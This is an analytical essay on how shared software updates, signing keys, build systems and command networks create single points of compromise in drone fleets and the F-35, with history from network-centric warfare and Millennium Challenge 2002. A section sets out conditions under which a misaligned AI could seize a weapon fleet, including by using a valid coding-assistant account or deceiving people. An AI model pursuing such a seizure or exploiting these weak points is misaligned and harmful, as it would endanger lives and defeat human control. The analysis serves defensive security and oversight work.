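# Software updates and networked command as single points of compromise in autonomous weapon fleets

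## How autonomous weapon fleets are updated and commanded

Autonomous weapons are drones, aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that carry out some or all of a mission under the control of their own software. They are software-defined weapons, meaning that much of what they can do depends on code the maker can change after delivery. Once in service, they keep receiving new software and new orders through a fairly small set of servers, keys, networks, programs and offices. Any one of these is a single point of compromise if capturing it would give control over many weapons at once. An artillery force in 1950 had few such points, because turning a hundred guns around required persuading a hundred crews.

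The Pentagon planned in September 2026 to buy about 60,000 small attack drones after its second "Gauntlet", a contest in which military operators fly competing companies' aircraft (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The first Gauntlet had led to orders for about 30,000, and the goal is more than 200,000 by 2027. If the nine companies that topped the second contest's two leaderboards split the order evenly, each would build about 6,700 drones and, presumably, keep supplying them with software.

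### The path of a software change

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small drone system is usually built. A flight controller keeps the aircraft stable and on its planned track. An onboard computer gathers sensor data and runs the flight logic. A radio or cellular link connects the aircraft to a ground control station, where the operator sits. The onboard software, called the autonomy stack, has layers for perception, planning, movement and coordination with other vehicles. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) counts the cloud, meaning the remote servers behind the ground station, as a full component of the system.

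Suppose a developer at a drone maker changes the code that a drone uses to tell trucks from buses. A colleague reviews the change before it joins the company's shared code base. A server called the build system then combines it with everything else in the release and turns the source code into a program the drone can run. Testers try out the finished program, but hardly anyone reads it, because it is machine code.

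Next, someone who holds the company's private key signs the release. This step, called code signing, adds a cryptographic mark that lets a device check who approved the software and that nobody has altered it since. Some organisations require several key holders for this step, a rule known as threshold approval. The signed release then goes onto an update server, and customers' ground stations or vehicles fetch it from there. An update that reaches the vehicle over a network, without a technician loading it by hand, is called an over-the-air update. The drone checks the signature against its root of trust, a key it accepts without further proof. If the check succeeds, the drone installs the software and restarts.

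A valid signature shows who signed the software but doesn't show that the software is harmless, so a bad change introduced before signing will pass every later check. Shrestha and colleagues note that an adversary who gets altered firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) onto a drone can take complete control of it.

Commercial products follow this path closely. *Managing your drone fleet just got a whole lot easier!* (2025), from the drone software company Auterion, describes how manufacturers publish releases centrally in Auterion Suite, while users receive a notice and download the software through the company's ground-control app. Ubuntu's *Managing OTA and telemetry in always-connected fleets* recommends a central software store to carmakers as "a single point of control" for updates. This sales argument is reasonable, since a fleet manager wants every vehicle to get the right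 version, but an attacker who took control of the store could use it to compromise the whole fleet.

Sherbinin and Gray (2025), in *Software-Defined Warships*, report that US Navy ships received their first over-the-air updates in combat in 2024, in the Red Sea, where the new code improved the Aegis combat system against Houthi missiles. They also report that Ukrainian engineers push updates to frontline equipment every night. Sherbinin is a serving naval officer and Gray co-founded a company that builds autonomous ships, so both have reasons to favour the trend. They still expect that some navigation, engineering and combat systems may remain physically separated from all outside networks (air-gapped), with crews loading new software by hand. The Aegis updates suggest that not all combat systems will remain separated.

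### The path of an order

Orders travel through a battle network, the links and shared software that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the network's work as a cycle. The network detects what is happening, turns the data into usable information, supports a decision, carries that decision to the forces, and then helps assess the result. Scouts, couriers, flags and telegraphs once did this work. According to CSIS, the volume of sensor data, the speed and spread of communications, and the advantage of deciding faster than an opponent have grown in recent decades.

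*Tasks overview*, part of the developer documentation from the US defence company Anduril, describes how its command software, Lattice, handles an order. If headquarters wants a drone to search a valley, for example, an operator creates a "task", a data record that holds a description, the objective with its parameters, and the identity of whoever initiated it. A service named Task Manager routes the task to the vehicle or team that will carry it out. The vehicle reports its progress, and Task Manager keeps the latest status on the common operating picture, the shared display commanders work from. Giving a weapon already in service a new mission or target in this way is called retasking.

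According to Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks*, the author of a task can be a person or a "system", so a program can issue orders through the same channel as an officer. An operator can cancel a task immediately if it has not yet been sent. After that, the operator can only request cancellation, which the vehicle's software accepts or rejects. The documentation's sample output includes a request rejected because the task is already active.

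ASDNews' *CDAO Awards Anduril Production Agreement* (2024) describes Anduril's data network as "linking the strategic level of war to the tactical edge". ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy* (2024) presents a related product as a way to meet the Pentagon's need to coordinate thousands of uncrewed vehicles. Both are company announcements, so they are better evidence of what Anduril intends than of how its products perform. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays a November announcement of the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a program for software that would let one operator direct vehicles from different makers in several domains. The Pentagon has yet to publish the results of the industry trials. If the software works as planned, dividing 60,000 drones among nine companies will protect the fleet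 much better against compromised updates than against compromised commands.

Offices can also concentrate authority. Scanlon (2026), in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, reports that the US defence secretary set up such an office in July 2026 as part of a push to field weapons faster. An office that sets common requirements for many fleets can also give them common software, so it matters here even if it never sends orders to drones in flight.

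Updates and commands often both pass through the ground station. Sharifi and colleagues stress that the station and drone must verify each other's identity, because a drone might otherwise carry out commands from a fake station. These checks keep out impostors but don't protect against an attacker who controls a genuine station.

### Four powers and a Russian example

A node on these paths can have up to four powers. It may be able to give orders, which redirect vehicles within the limits of their existing software. It may be able to change the software, which moves those limits and can alter how a vehicle responds to a proper order. It may be able to cut off service by withholding updates, links or data. It may also be able to alter what commanders see, for example by showing a drone at its base after it has left. Altering what commanders see doesn't move any vehicle by itself, but it can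 delay objections to the use of the other three powers.

A 2025 cyberattack in Russia shows how the power to update a fleet can be separate from the power to command it. A volunteer group, Russian Hackers for the Front, produces "1001", a firmware that removes the manufacturer's limits from Chinese-made DJI drones so that soldiers can use them as weapons. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* describes how a central server supplies the firmware to special laptops at more than 400 service centres, where staff install it on each drone. The service network claimed to have converted 250,000 drones by the end of May 2025, though at least one outside expert has called figures of this kind unverifiable.

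The intruders reached the servers, put a false message on the laptops' screens and then switched the servers off, which cut off service. They apparently did not change the firmware, but the only evidence for this is the developers' own account, reported in The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The attack therefore mainly affected drones still awaiting conversion, which Shakirov puts at 500 to 560 a day. A corrupted release would have been far worse, and harder to undo, because an owner cannot remove "1001" from a drone once it is installed. In a German case that became public in November 2026, intruders did get malicious code into an update for the drone maker Quantum Systems' mission-planning software, according to Anadolu's *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı*.

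### Counting approvals in a fleet of 5,000 drones

Nodes also differ in reach (how many vehicles they affect), in speed, and in how easily someone can reverse the effect. For example, a hypothetical army owns 5,000 drones of one type, all running the same code (a software monoculture). It has 100 ground stations with 50 drones each. A headquarters program can task any drone that is switched on and in contact, which at a given moment is 1,000 of them. The table counts the people, accounts or keys that must cooperate, knowingly or because someone has captured them, before the drones change behaviour.

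| Node | Who must agree | Drones affected | Speed | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2 (author and reviewer) | 5,000 | Weeks, with the next release | A new signed release |
| Build system | 1 administrator account | 5,000 | Weeks, with the next release | A new release from a clean build system |
| Signing key plus update server | 2, or 4 if signing takes three of five key holders | 5,000 | Days | New keys on every drone |
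| Update server alone | 1 administrator account | 5,000, but it can only withhold updates | Hours | Restoring the server |
| Headquarters program | 1 operator account | 1,000 in contact | Seconds | A counter-order, if the link holds and the drone has not struck |
| Ground stations | 100 crews | 50 per crew | Minutes | A counter-order, as above |

For each node that can change every drone's behaviour, let *a* be the number of separate compromises an attacker needs to control it. The fleet's protection is the smallest *a*, here min(2, 1, 4, 100) = 1, and the weak spot is the build system. Requiring three of five key holders to sign each update would leave the minimum at 1, because they sign whatever the build system gives them. Adding a second, independent build system whose output had to match the first's would raise the minimum to 2.

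The count can also overstate how well a fleet is protected. If each of the 100 crews must approve an update before installing it, the count rises by 100, but a crew cannot tell a good signed release from a bad one. Loading software by hand has the same weakness when every team loads a copy of the same file, because this slows a bad release without requiring anyone else's consent. Two approvals from the same source should count as one. For example, an AI system that writes code and a second copy of it that reviews the code may well share a fault or an aim.

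Commands from headquarters take effect within seconds but reach only the drones in contact with it, while a change made in the build system can reach every drone in this fleet, but not until the next release. That delay gives defenders time to find a malicious change. The maker might also stage the rollout, sending a release to 250 drones first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This can catch harmful changes whose effects appear early.

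### Misaligned AI and the conditions for a seizure

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines an AI system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and as misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. A slightly narrower definition is useful for weapons, in which a misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The paper also distinguishes a system's capabilities (what it could do) from its propensities (what it would do with those capabilities).

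Servers and networks don't determine an AI system's access (the channels through which it can affect the world) or its permissions (the actions it is authorised to take). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both as features of the deployment environment, along with how critical the setting is. It adds that competition may push those who deploy AI to loosen such limits where they cause delays or add expense. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesises that decision-makers under military pressure may give AI systems sensitive data, the ability to issue commands and freedom to act without human approval.

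For a fleet of weapons, these ideas come down to four conditions that a misaligned AI would have to meet together:

1. Access: it can operate a node, whether because someone gave it an account there or because it broke in.
2. Authority: the vehicles accept what the node sends, as correctly signed software or as a genuine order.
3. Reach: enough vehicles respond to matter.
4. Time: the effect arrives before humans notice, agree on what is happening and stop it.

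In the invented fleet, the update server gives an attacker access and reach but no authority over behaviour, since the drones reject unsigned code. A single ground station gives authority over only 50 aircraft. The headquarters program satisfies the first two conditions and a good part of the third, so the outcome depends on how quickly humans can respond. Harper reports that all 11 platforms that flew the long-distance test in Gauntlet 2 reached 15 kilometres. At an assumed 60 kilometres an hour, that flight takes 15 minutes, and the whole human response has to fit within that time. Cutting the link may not help if the drones have onboard autonomy, the ability to continue a mission with no link to an operator. If the build system is compromised, engineers have weeks to find the change, but once 5,000 drones act on it, the time to respond may be just as short.

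Other events, such as an intrusion by humans, can look much the same from a command post. A human intruder needs the same four conditions but usually has to gain access from outside, whereas a misaligned AI may already have a valid account as a coding assistant or mission planner, which makes defences against outsiders less useful. A human intruder also works for people whom a government can deter or bargain with.

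In a coup, people who hold or seize authority use the weapons unlawfully. An AI that helps them because they told it to is aligned to the plotters, however bad the result. The dangers of a coup and of misaligned AI can still combine, because plotters who replace soldiers with AI systems must give those systems the access and authority that a misaligned one would need.

An accidental software fault can disable a whole fleet if every vehicle runs the same code. In 1997, a division by zero in the engineering control system of the cruiser USS *Yorktown*, a test ship for naval automation, left the ship without power for more than two hours, according to Sherbinin and Gray. Unlike an accidental fault, an attacker can hide from the engineers investigating the failure, wait for a convenient moment, and change tactics when they respond. Commanders whose drones have just stopped following orders may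 need hours to determine whether the cause is a fault or an attack, but they may have only minutes if the fleet is already in the air.

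## Network-centric warfare and its critics, from separate radios to Iraq in 2003

For most of the twentieth century, the parts of an armed force could rarely exchange data. An artillery battalion used its own equipment to calculate where to aim, a destroyer pointed its guns with a computer built into the ship, and supply clerks kept records that neither could access. Soldiers and engineers call these stovepiped systems, because each serves one branch or task and does not connect to the others.

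The separation was a serious handicap when the United States invaded Grenada in 1983. The services' radios were often incompatible, so Army troops ashore struggled to call on Navy ships off the coast. Nineteen years later, General William Kernan, the head of US Joint Forces Command, described a similar problem in a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The Army and the Marines had built two command systems that "can't talk to one another", and the three organisations had to build a bridge between the systems.

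The missing connection also gave some unintended protection. Before the bridge existed, an intruder in the Marines' command system would not have gained a path into the Army's, which limited how many weapons a single break-in could affect.

US nuclear forces relied on a different kind of separation. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System carries messages, including a president's launch order, to missile crews, submarines and bombers. Its commander said, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address" (The Washington Times, 2019). The system became fully operational in January 1968 and used 8-inch floppy disks until June 2019, according to Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye*. Insinna, in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*, reported that solid-state storage had replaced the disks but the system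 itself remained.

This air-gapped system was hardly fragmented, since it served all three arms of the nuclear force. An air gap makes a system harder to enter but does not limit how far an intruder can reach once inside. Stovepipes limit that reach, though they do little to keep an intruder out of any one system.

### The argument of 1998

Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, an adviser to the Pentagon's Joint Staff, wanted to replace the stovepipes. Their January 1998 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, set out the idea of network-centric warfare. It began with business, where some retailers had beaten their rivals by passing sales data straight to suppliers. The two men expected armed forces to gain in the same way from sharing information.

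An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, describes Metcalfe's Law as the principle underlying network-centric warfare. Under this law, a network's value grows roughly with the square of its number of members, because *n* members can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten radios can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950.

The network would connect three layers, which the Center for Strategic Decision Research's *Network-Centric Operations* calls the sensor, command and shooter grids. A 2001 Pentagon report to Congress, summarised in another AFCEA article, describes a chain of effects in which better connections lead to more sharing, which improves both the information and everyone's common understanding of the situation. Units can then coordinate among themselves (self-synchronisation) and commanders can decide faster (speed of command), and both make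 the force more effective. For example, if a patrol reports a tank column and every nearby unit sees the report, an aircraft and an artillery battery can agree on which of them will fire without waiting for a general.

In the last step, the enemy runs out of options. Hammes, a Marine colonel, replied to the article in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, where he summarised the prediction as total dominance over opponents who would have no choice but to submit. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* accordingly places the idea among doctrines of "strategic paralysis".

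The connections that make a large network valuable to its owner also make it valuable to an intruder. If 1,000 units share one network, they can form 499,500 pairs, and an intruder who captures one unit has a possible path to 999 others. If the owner splits them into ten sealed networks of 100, the number of pairs falls to 49,500 and the intruder has a possible path to only 99 others. By Metcalfe's Law, the split therefore removes about nine-tenths of both the network's value and the intruder's reach. Some later writers think value grows more slowly, in proportion to *n* log *n*. On that formula, the ten small networks keep two-thirds of the large one's value, which makes splitting it look much more worthwhile.

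Self-synchronisation creates another weakness because units act on what a shared display shows. An intruder who can alter the display may be able to make them move without sending a false order. In an older force, false information at headquarters had to pass through a commander's judgement and a chain of orders before any unit moved.

Cebrowski later directed the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which promoted network-centric warfare across the services. Efforts that grew out of the idea include Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, and the Army's Next Generation Command and Control network. *The US Military Rigged a War Game* calls the joint effort an echo of a concept the Pentagon tested in its 2002 Millennium Challenge exercise.

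### Millennium Challenge 2002

The exercise ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002 and cost about $250 million. It involved 13,500 people, nine sites with live forces and 17 simulation sites, and its staff linked 42 computer models into one system. Joint Forces Command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", in which US forces would use superior information to win quickly. The scenario, set in 2007, pitted a US force called Blue against Red, the forces of a rogue general in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the Red commander.

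In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) described how he kept Blue from intercepting Red's most important communications. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, some of them on motorcycles according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002). Control towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights. Red reserved electronic channels for urgent tactical messages and routine traffic, and otherwise relied on broad orders to subordinates who had known each other for years. Van Riper wanted to be "in command" of forces that operated "out of any direct control".

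Red struck first, with missiles and aircraft. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, puts Blue's simulated losses at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, within ten minutes. The controllers then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship, and continued the exercise.

This result is weak evidence about how a real fleet would have fared. Kernan explained that the live ships had to stay in approved training lanes near the coast, and that the simulation had moved the virtual fleet there too, within easy reach of Red. His staff had also switched off the ships' modelled self-defence systems because they kept firing at civilian traffic. Micah Zenko, a writer on war games whom Jones interviewed, defended refloating the ships because the live training could not realistically have gone ahead without them. Red could also plan its attack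 in advance, and it rehearsed with part of its air force the day before. Couriers suited that kind of attack but would have been a poor way to change the plan halfway through.

The evidence on communications is better. The exercise staff assumed in their model that once Blue had destroyed parts of Red's network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones that Blue could intercept. They dropped this assumption only after detailed briefings on how Red worked. Blue's sensors could not find the Red commander in the simulation, so from 5 August the controllers scripted his location each day until a planned raid killed him on 9 August. Blue had trouble finding a headquarters that gave off few signals, and would presumably have found it at least as hard to send convincing false orders to people who knew the commander personally.

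Red did lose control of its forces to the office that ran the exercise. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave guidance directly to the officer playing Red's chief of staff. Controllers decided which Red air defences would be active and later scripted the surrender of troops on two islands. A real army would have been harder to take over in this way, but Red's use of couriers did not protect it against someone with authority over the whole force.

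Van Riper concluded that the result was "preordained" and that the exercise could not validate the concepts. Kernan rejected that charge but accepted that much of the criticism was valid from Van Riper's position. The official account, U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, calls the event "a major milestone".

### The invasion of Iraq

US forces tested the idea against a real enemy in the Iraq war seven months later, though without a controlled comparison. Satellite-linked terminals in some of their vehicles reported each vehicle's position and showed crews where other friendly units were. Headquarters could follow the advance almost as it happened.

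The Center for Strategic Decision Research describes a force that conquered Iraq, a country the size of France, in only 20 days with three Army divisions. In the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, Cebrowski cited Iraq and Afghanistan as encouraging evidence of progress. The Lexington Institute's *The Challenge and Promise of Network-Centric Warfare* agreed that the two wars showed the approach worked, but noted that the opponents were markedly inferior. Their weakness makes it hard to say how much of the speed came from the network.

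The network worked less well for front-line officers. Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone led the armoured battalion that seized a bridge over the Euphrates near Baghdad in early April 2003. A much larger Iraqi force with tanks attacked the battalion that night. Marcone later told the journalist David Talbot that he had known almost nothing about the Iraqi forces around the bridge. Talbot also found that some advancing units had outrun their high-capacity communications links, and that others waited hours for intelligence to download.

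The network tracked friendly forces better than the enemy because friendly vehicles reported their own positions. Iraqi units did not, so someone had to find them, interpret the sensor data and get the result to a moving battalion before it was out of date. Headquarters had a good picture of where its own units were, and an intruder would need the same information to misdirect them. The network was less useful to Marcone, who had to find the enemy by fighting.

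### Fragility, overload and micromanagement

Critics had anticipated parts of this. Barnett (1999), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Network-Centric Warfare*, argued that the shared display could bury people in "data masquerading as information". He also worried that a commander who acts faster than an opponent can respond may mistake the opponent's silence for a decision and end up reacting to his own signals. Barnett thought that faster data should give commanders more time to think. This advice also applies to sabotage, because a staff that uses the time saved to check a strange order is more likely to catch a forged one.

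Barnett also feared that an almost unlimited flow of data would turn commanders into "control freaks". Another paper from the Center for Strategic Decision Research gives this concern some support. Some European leaders praised identical displays because they let senior officers make more centralised decisions, while people on both sides of the Atlantic worried that those officers would micromanage. Micromanagement matters for security because a false instruction from a distant headquarters looks ordinary to units that have learned to expect detailed instructions from there.

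Scherrer (2003), an Air Force major at the Naval War College, examined the critical vulnerabilities of networked forces. The Congressional Research Service (2004) listed offshore outsourcing and asymmetric threats among the issues for lawmakers, and discussed the perverse consequences of relying on data in part of an appendix. In *Caught in the Net*, Mukunda and Troy (2009) looked for lessons in the banks' experience of the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is apt because links that had spread risk among banks in normal times carried losses from one bank to the next in the crisis.

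The advocates had a good answer to part of this. GCN (1998) reported that Cebrowski himself warned against tightly integrated systems run from the top, which he associated with high risk and falling returns. Self-synchronisation was supposed to push decisions downwards, so a general who used the network to direct individual platoons was misusing it. The AFCEA article on Metcalfe's Law objects to the name "network-centric", arguing that networks have no centre. If an enemy destroys one node, messages can travel around the gap.

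This reply works if an attacker destroys part of the network, but much less well if the attacker captures it. A thousand radios can route messages around a destroyed relay, but they can all still accept a bad order from a valid account or install a bad update with a valid signature. Barnett's own remedy, many cheap nodes that are each worth no more than the connectivity they provide, has the same limit. The Pentagon's plan for 60,000 small drones comes close to this for the aircraft, since losing one costs little, but it doesn't make a shared build system or command program less valuable to an attacker.

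Success in Iraq did not settle the matter. Critics quoted by AFCEA asked how networked forces would cope with near-equal opponents who could attack the network itself, which Iraq in 2003 had little ability to do.

### How isolated the isolated systems were

Isolating military networks from the internet protected them less than defenders of the practice hoped. In 2008, malicious software spread through US military networks, including classified ones with no direct internet connection, which it reached on a removable drive. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary who disclosed the episode in 2010, called it the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time. The clean-up took more than a year, and the breach helped persuade the Pentagon to create Cyber Command. No public account describes the software altering an order or a weapon.

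Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, physically damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It reached the plant's isolated control equipment and probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Operators saw normal readings while the machines were failing.

Stuxnet's creators had to program its goals in advance because they could not count on a live connection. That was enough to sabotage stationary machines that did the same job every day. Retasking a moving army would have required new information and repeated orders. In *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, Olejnik similarly argues that intruders can get past air gaps but would struggle to keep access reliable enough to prepare and carry out an attack. He adds that supply-chain tampering remains a risk because the altered part arrives with the equipment.

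Old or unusual technology helps in the same limited way. A French military academy report that Olejnik cites says weapons offer few points of entry, partly because they use atypical technologies. But *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 of weapons under development and found that testers using fairly simple tools took control of systems and worked largely undetected, while programme officials believed their systems were secure. The opinion of the people who run a system is therefore poor evidence of its safety, and this applies to the floppy disks too. The weapons tested were newer and more networked, however, so the results don't show how a radio from 1970 would have done.

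### Redirecting a fragmented force

An intruder who wanted to redirect an entire older force would have had to break into each of its systems separately. If there were five, for artillery, naval guns, aircraft, air defence and supply, and the intruder had an independent one-in-five chance of taking over each, the probability of taking all five would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. For a single shared network with the same protection, the probability would be one in five. The fragmented force does worse if losing even one system is a disaster, because the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

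The advantage also shrinks as the separate systems get weaker. If the intruder has a 90 per cent chance of compromising each one, the chance of compromising all five is 59 per cent. The advantage shrinks further if one contractor maintains them all, because the five chances are no longer independent.

Access alone would not have been enough, because each system had its own message formats, codes and procedures, and people still aimed and fired most of the weapons. A human intelligence service would have needed experts on each system, an agent or a stolen device in several places, and false orders that would satisfy crews who might call back to check. It would also have had to time its actions carefully, since one strange fire mission could have made other crews suspicious.

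A misaligned AI with today's abilities could quickly learn five obscure message formats and work on all of them at once, so variety alone would protect the force less than it did against human spies. But the AI would have no account on most of the old equipment, and often no computer there to run on. To get from one system to another, it would have to recruit or deceive people, any of whom might report it. The fragmentation would give it one advantage, because a gun crew that recognised a forged order might need hours to warn another service it could not reach by radio.

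## The F-35 and its dependence on one line of software

The F-35 is close to the opposite of a fragmented force. Lockheed Martin builds the single-seat stealth fighter for three US services and foreign buyers, and had delivered more than 1,340 by July 2026, according to its *F-35 Lightning II Fast Facts* (2026). General David Goldfein, a former US Air Force chief of staff, called it "a computer that happens to fly", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Every F-35 has a pilot, so it isn't an autonomous weapon, but it is a useful case because about 20 countries have signed up for an aircraft that almost none of them can update on their own.

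### Flight software, mission data and logistics

The aircraft's operating software combines sensor data and runs the displays, electronic warfare equipment and weapons. Lockheed Martin writes it, a joint American, British and Australian team tests it, and the F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the programme for all buyers, releases it. Jets with the older Technology Refresh 2 (TR-2) computers and jets with the newer TR-3 computers receive separate series of releases.

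Mission data files describe the threats an F-35 may meet. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains that the jet uses them to recognise enemy radars and to plot the route on which it is hardest to detect. The US Reprogramming Laboratory supplies mission data for the F-35, and a US Air Force unit, the Partner Support Complex, programs and tests the files for foreign buyers. Its parent, the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, lists 11 countries that fully fund this work. US policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States. According to the analyst Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, Britain asked for its own laboratory and Washington refused in 2009.

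The F-35's logistics system tracks maintenance, orders spare parts and supports mission planning. It is also the channel that carries software updates and mission data to the jets. The Pentagon is replacing the original version, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a chain in which each squadron's equipment connects to a national hub, which connects to a central unit that exchanges data with Lockheed Martin's global support system.

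This chain reaches nearly every F-35 in the world, but slowly. Units began receiving the last planned version of ALIS in June 2024, and the programme expected to finish installing it everywhere in the second half of 2025. ODIN releases are supposed to come every six months, each after 18 months of development.

Buyers have worried about the data they send back. Insinna (2019), in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t*, reported that two countries had considered leaving, apparently over ALIS and their national data. An Italian wing commander said that year that he had to reveal that a jet was grounded to get a spare part from abroad, but wanted to keep unrelated information at home. The programme was then preparing filters to let each country choose what to share. These filters control the data that leaves a country but do little to check the software that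 comes in.

### A year without deliveries

TR-3 is a $1.9 billion package of new processors, memory, cockpit displays and software. Lockheed Martin planned to deliver the first jets with it in July 2023. The first software release was only supposed to reproduce what older jets could already do, but it did not work properly on the new hardware. Test pilots had trouble with the radar and the displays, and sometimes the software failed to start.

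The US services refused to accept the jets for a year. Lockheed Martin kept building them and parked them outside, until officials worried about having more than 100 valuable aircraft on company property. In July 2024 the services agreed to take jets with a truncated version of the software, which switched off combat functions that older F-35s already had. The Pentagon withheld about $5 million per jet, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). All 110 aircraft that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023.

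General James Hecker, who commanded US air forces in Europe, warned that month against thinking "that the TR-3 problems are over" (Losey, 2024, *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects*). The problems continued. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* reports that 158 TR-3 jets had been delivered by the end of September 2025, about a fifth of the 812 F-35s that the US services had received, but the services had yet to receive a TR-3 jet that could fight. Lockheed Martin told Defense One (2025) that it had completed all the TR-3 work its contract required.

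GAO blames the delay on software, but also on an immature processor design, a late sensor system and shortages of parts. The delay stopped deliveries of new jets, while the older ones kept flying. However, DOT&E concluded that the programme could not repair the older jets' TR-2 software while it was developing the TR-3 software, and no F-35 of either type gained a new combat capability in the 2025 fiscal year.

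GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. Air Force officials attributed the latest drop partly to the new jets without usable software, along with scarce parts and corrosion. Foreign buyers had to wait too. *Snapshot* (Thomas, 2026) reported in June that fewer than 30 per cent of Britain's F-35Bs had the configuration needed for Block 4, the next set of upgrades. Older jets also need new hardware, and a US Navy depot finished its first F-35B conversions only that month, according to *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades* (Satam, 2026). One supplier's trouble with one software package therefore held back air forces on several continents without any attack taking place.

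### The "kill switch"

In March 2025 the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. European newspapers revived an old rumour that Washington could disable exported F-35s remotely. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, replied on 5 March that "we have no indication that this is possible". Two days later the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block its jets from outside, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to defend itself with them. Lockheed Martin then cited both statements in emails to reporters.

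The Joint Program Office told Breaking Defense (2025) and other outlets, "There is no kill switch." By then, Canada and Portugal were publicly reconsidering their plans to buy the F-35, as Gizmodo reported, although neither government had mentioned a kill switch.

No one has produced evidence that the switch exists. But the denials are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Lockheed Martin was citing its customers, who have limited means of checking. China Military Online's *Purchases of US-made fighter jets highlight Europe's defense autonomy dilemma* (2026) points out that the United States keeps control of the core source code. The site belongs to the Chinese military, which has an interest in making American jets look like a bad purchase, but Western specialists describe much the same dependence.

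TWZ argued more narrowly that Washington doesn't need a kill switch because it can stop supporting the jets. Many of the electronic boxes are sealed, and buyers must send them to designated facilities for repair. A country that lost access could use up its stock of spares and strip some jets to keep others flying, but those jets would go to war with out-of-date information about enemy defences. There is a precedent for such a cut-off in Turkey, which the United States and its partners expelled from the programme in 2019 after it bought Russian air defence missiles. They also withheld jets Turkey had already paid for.

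Specialists disagree about how fast a fleet would decline. TWZ expects it to start becoming unusable quickly, mainly for lack of parts. *No, You Can't Just 'Jailbreak' the F-35* (The Aviationist, 2026) predicts "a gradual erosion of capability" and compares the jet to a phone that still makes calls but no longer gets updates.

The older jets received no new flight software between May 2022 and at least September 2025, yet Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) reported that F-35s were flying over Iran in March 2026. F-35s can evidently operate for some years on old flight software. But those jets still had US support for their parts and mission data, so their record is weak evidence of how a country would fare if it lost software updates, parts and mission data all at once. Such a country would probably run short of parts first, and its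 mission data would go out of date soon afterwards, long before the age of its flight software mattered much.

Justin Bronk, an air power researcher at the British think tank RUSI, doubted that the F-35 was the right thing to worry about. He argued that if a country also relies on the United States for targeting, satellite communications and munitions, mission data "isn't your main problem". This is a fair point about European defence, but the wider dependence makes the buyers' position worse, since a single government could withdraw all of these together.

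The debate returned in February 2026, when Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". Jailbreaking a device means removing its maker's restrictions so that it accepts other software. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, noted that Tuinman gave no details and that a jailbroken jet would still need American parts. Tuinman thought the F-35 would remain better than other fighters even without updates. The Aviationist replied that the jet almost certainly rejects software without a valid signature. It inferred this from how engineers normally protect military aircraft, because the details are classified. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Jailbreaking the F-35 Fighter Jet*, treated the episode as a sign of growing concern abroad about dependence on the United States.

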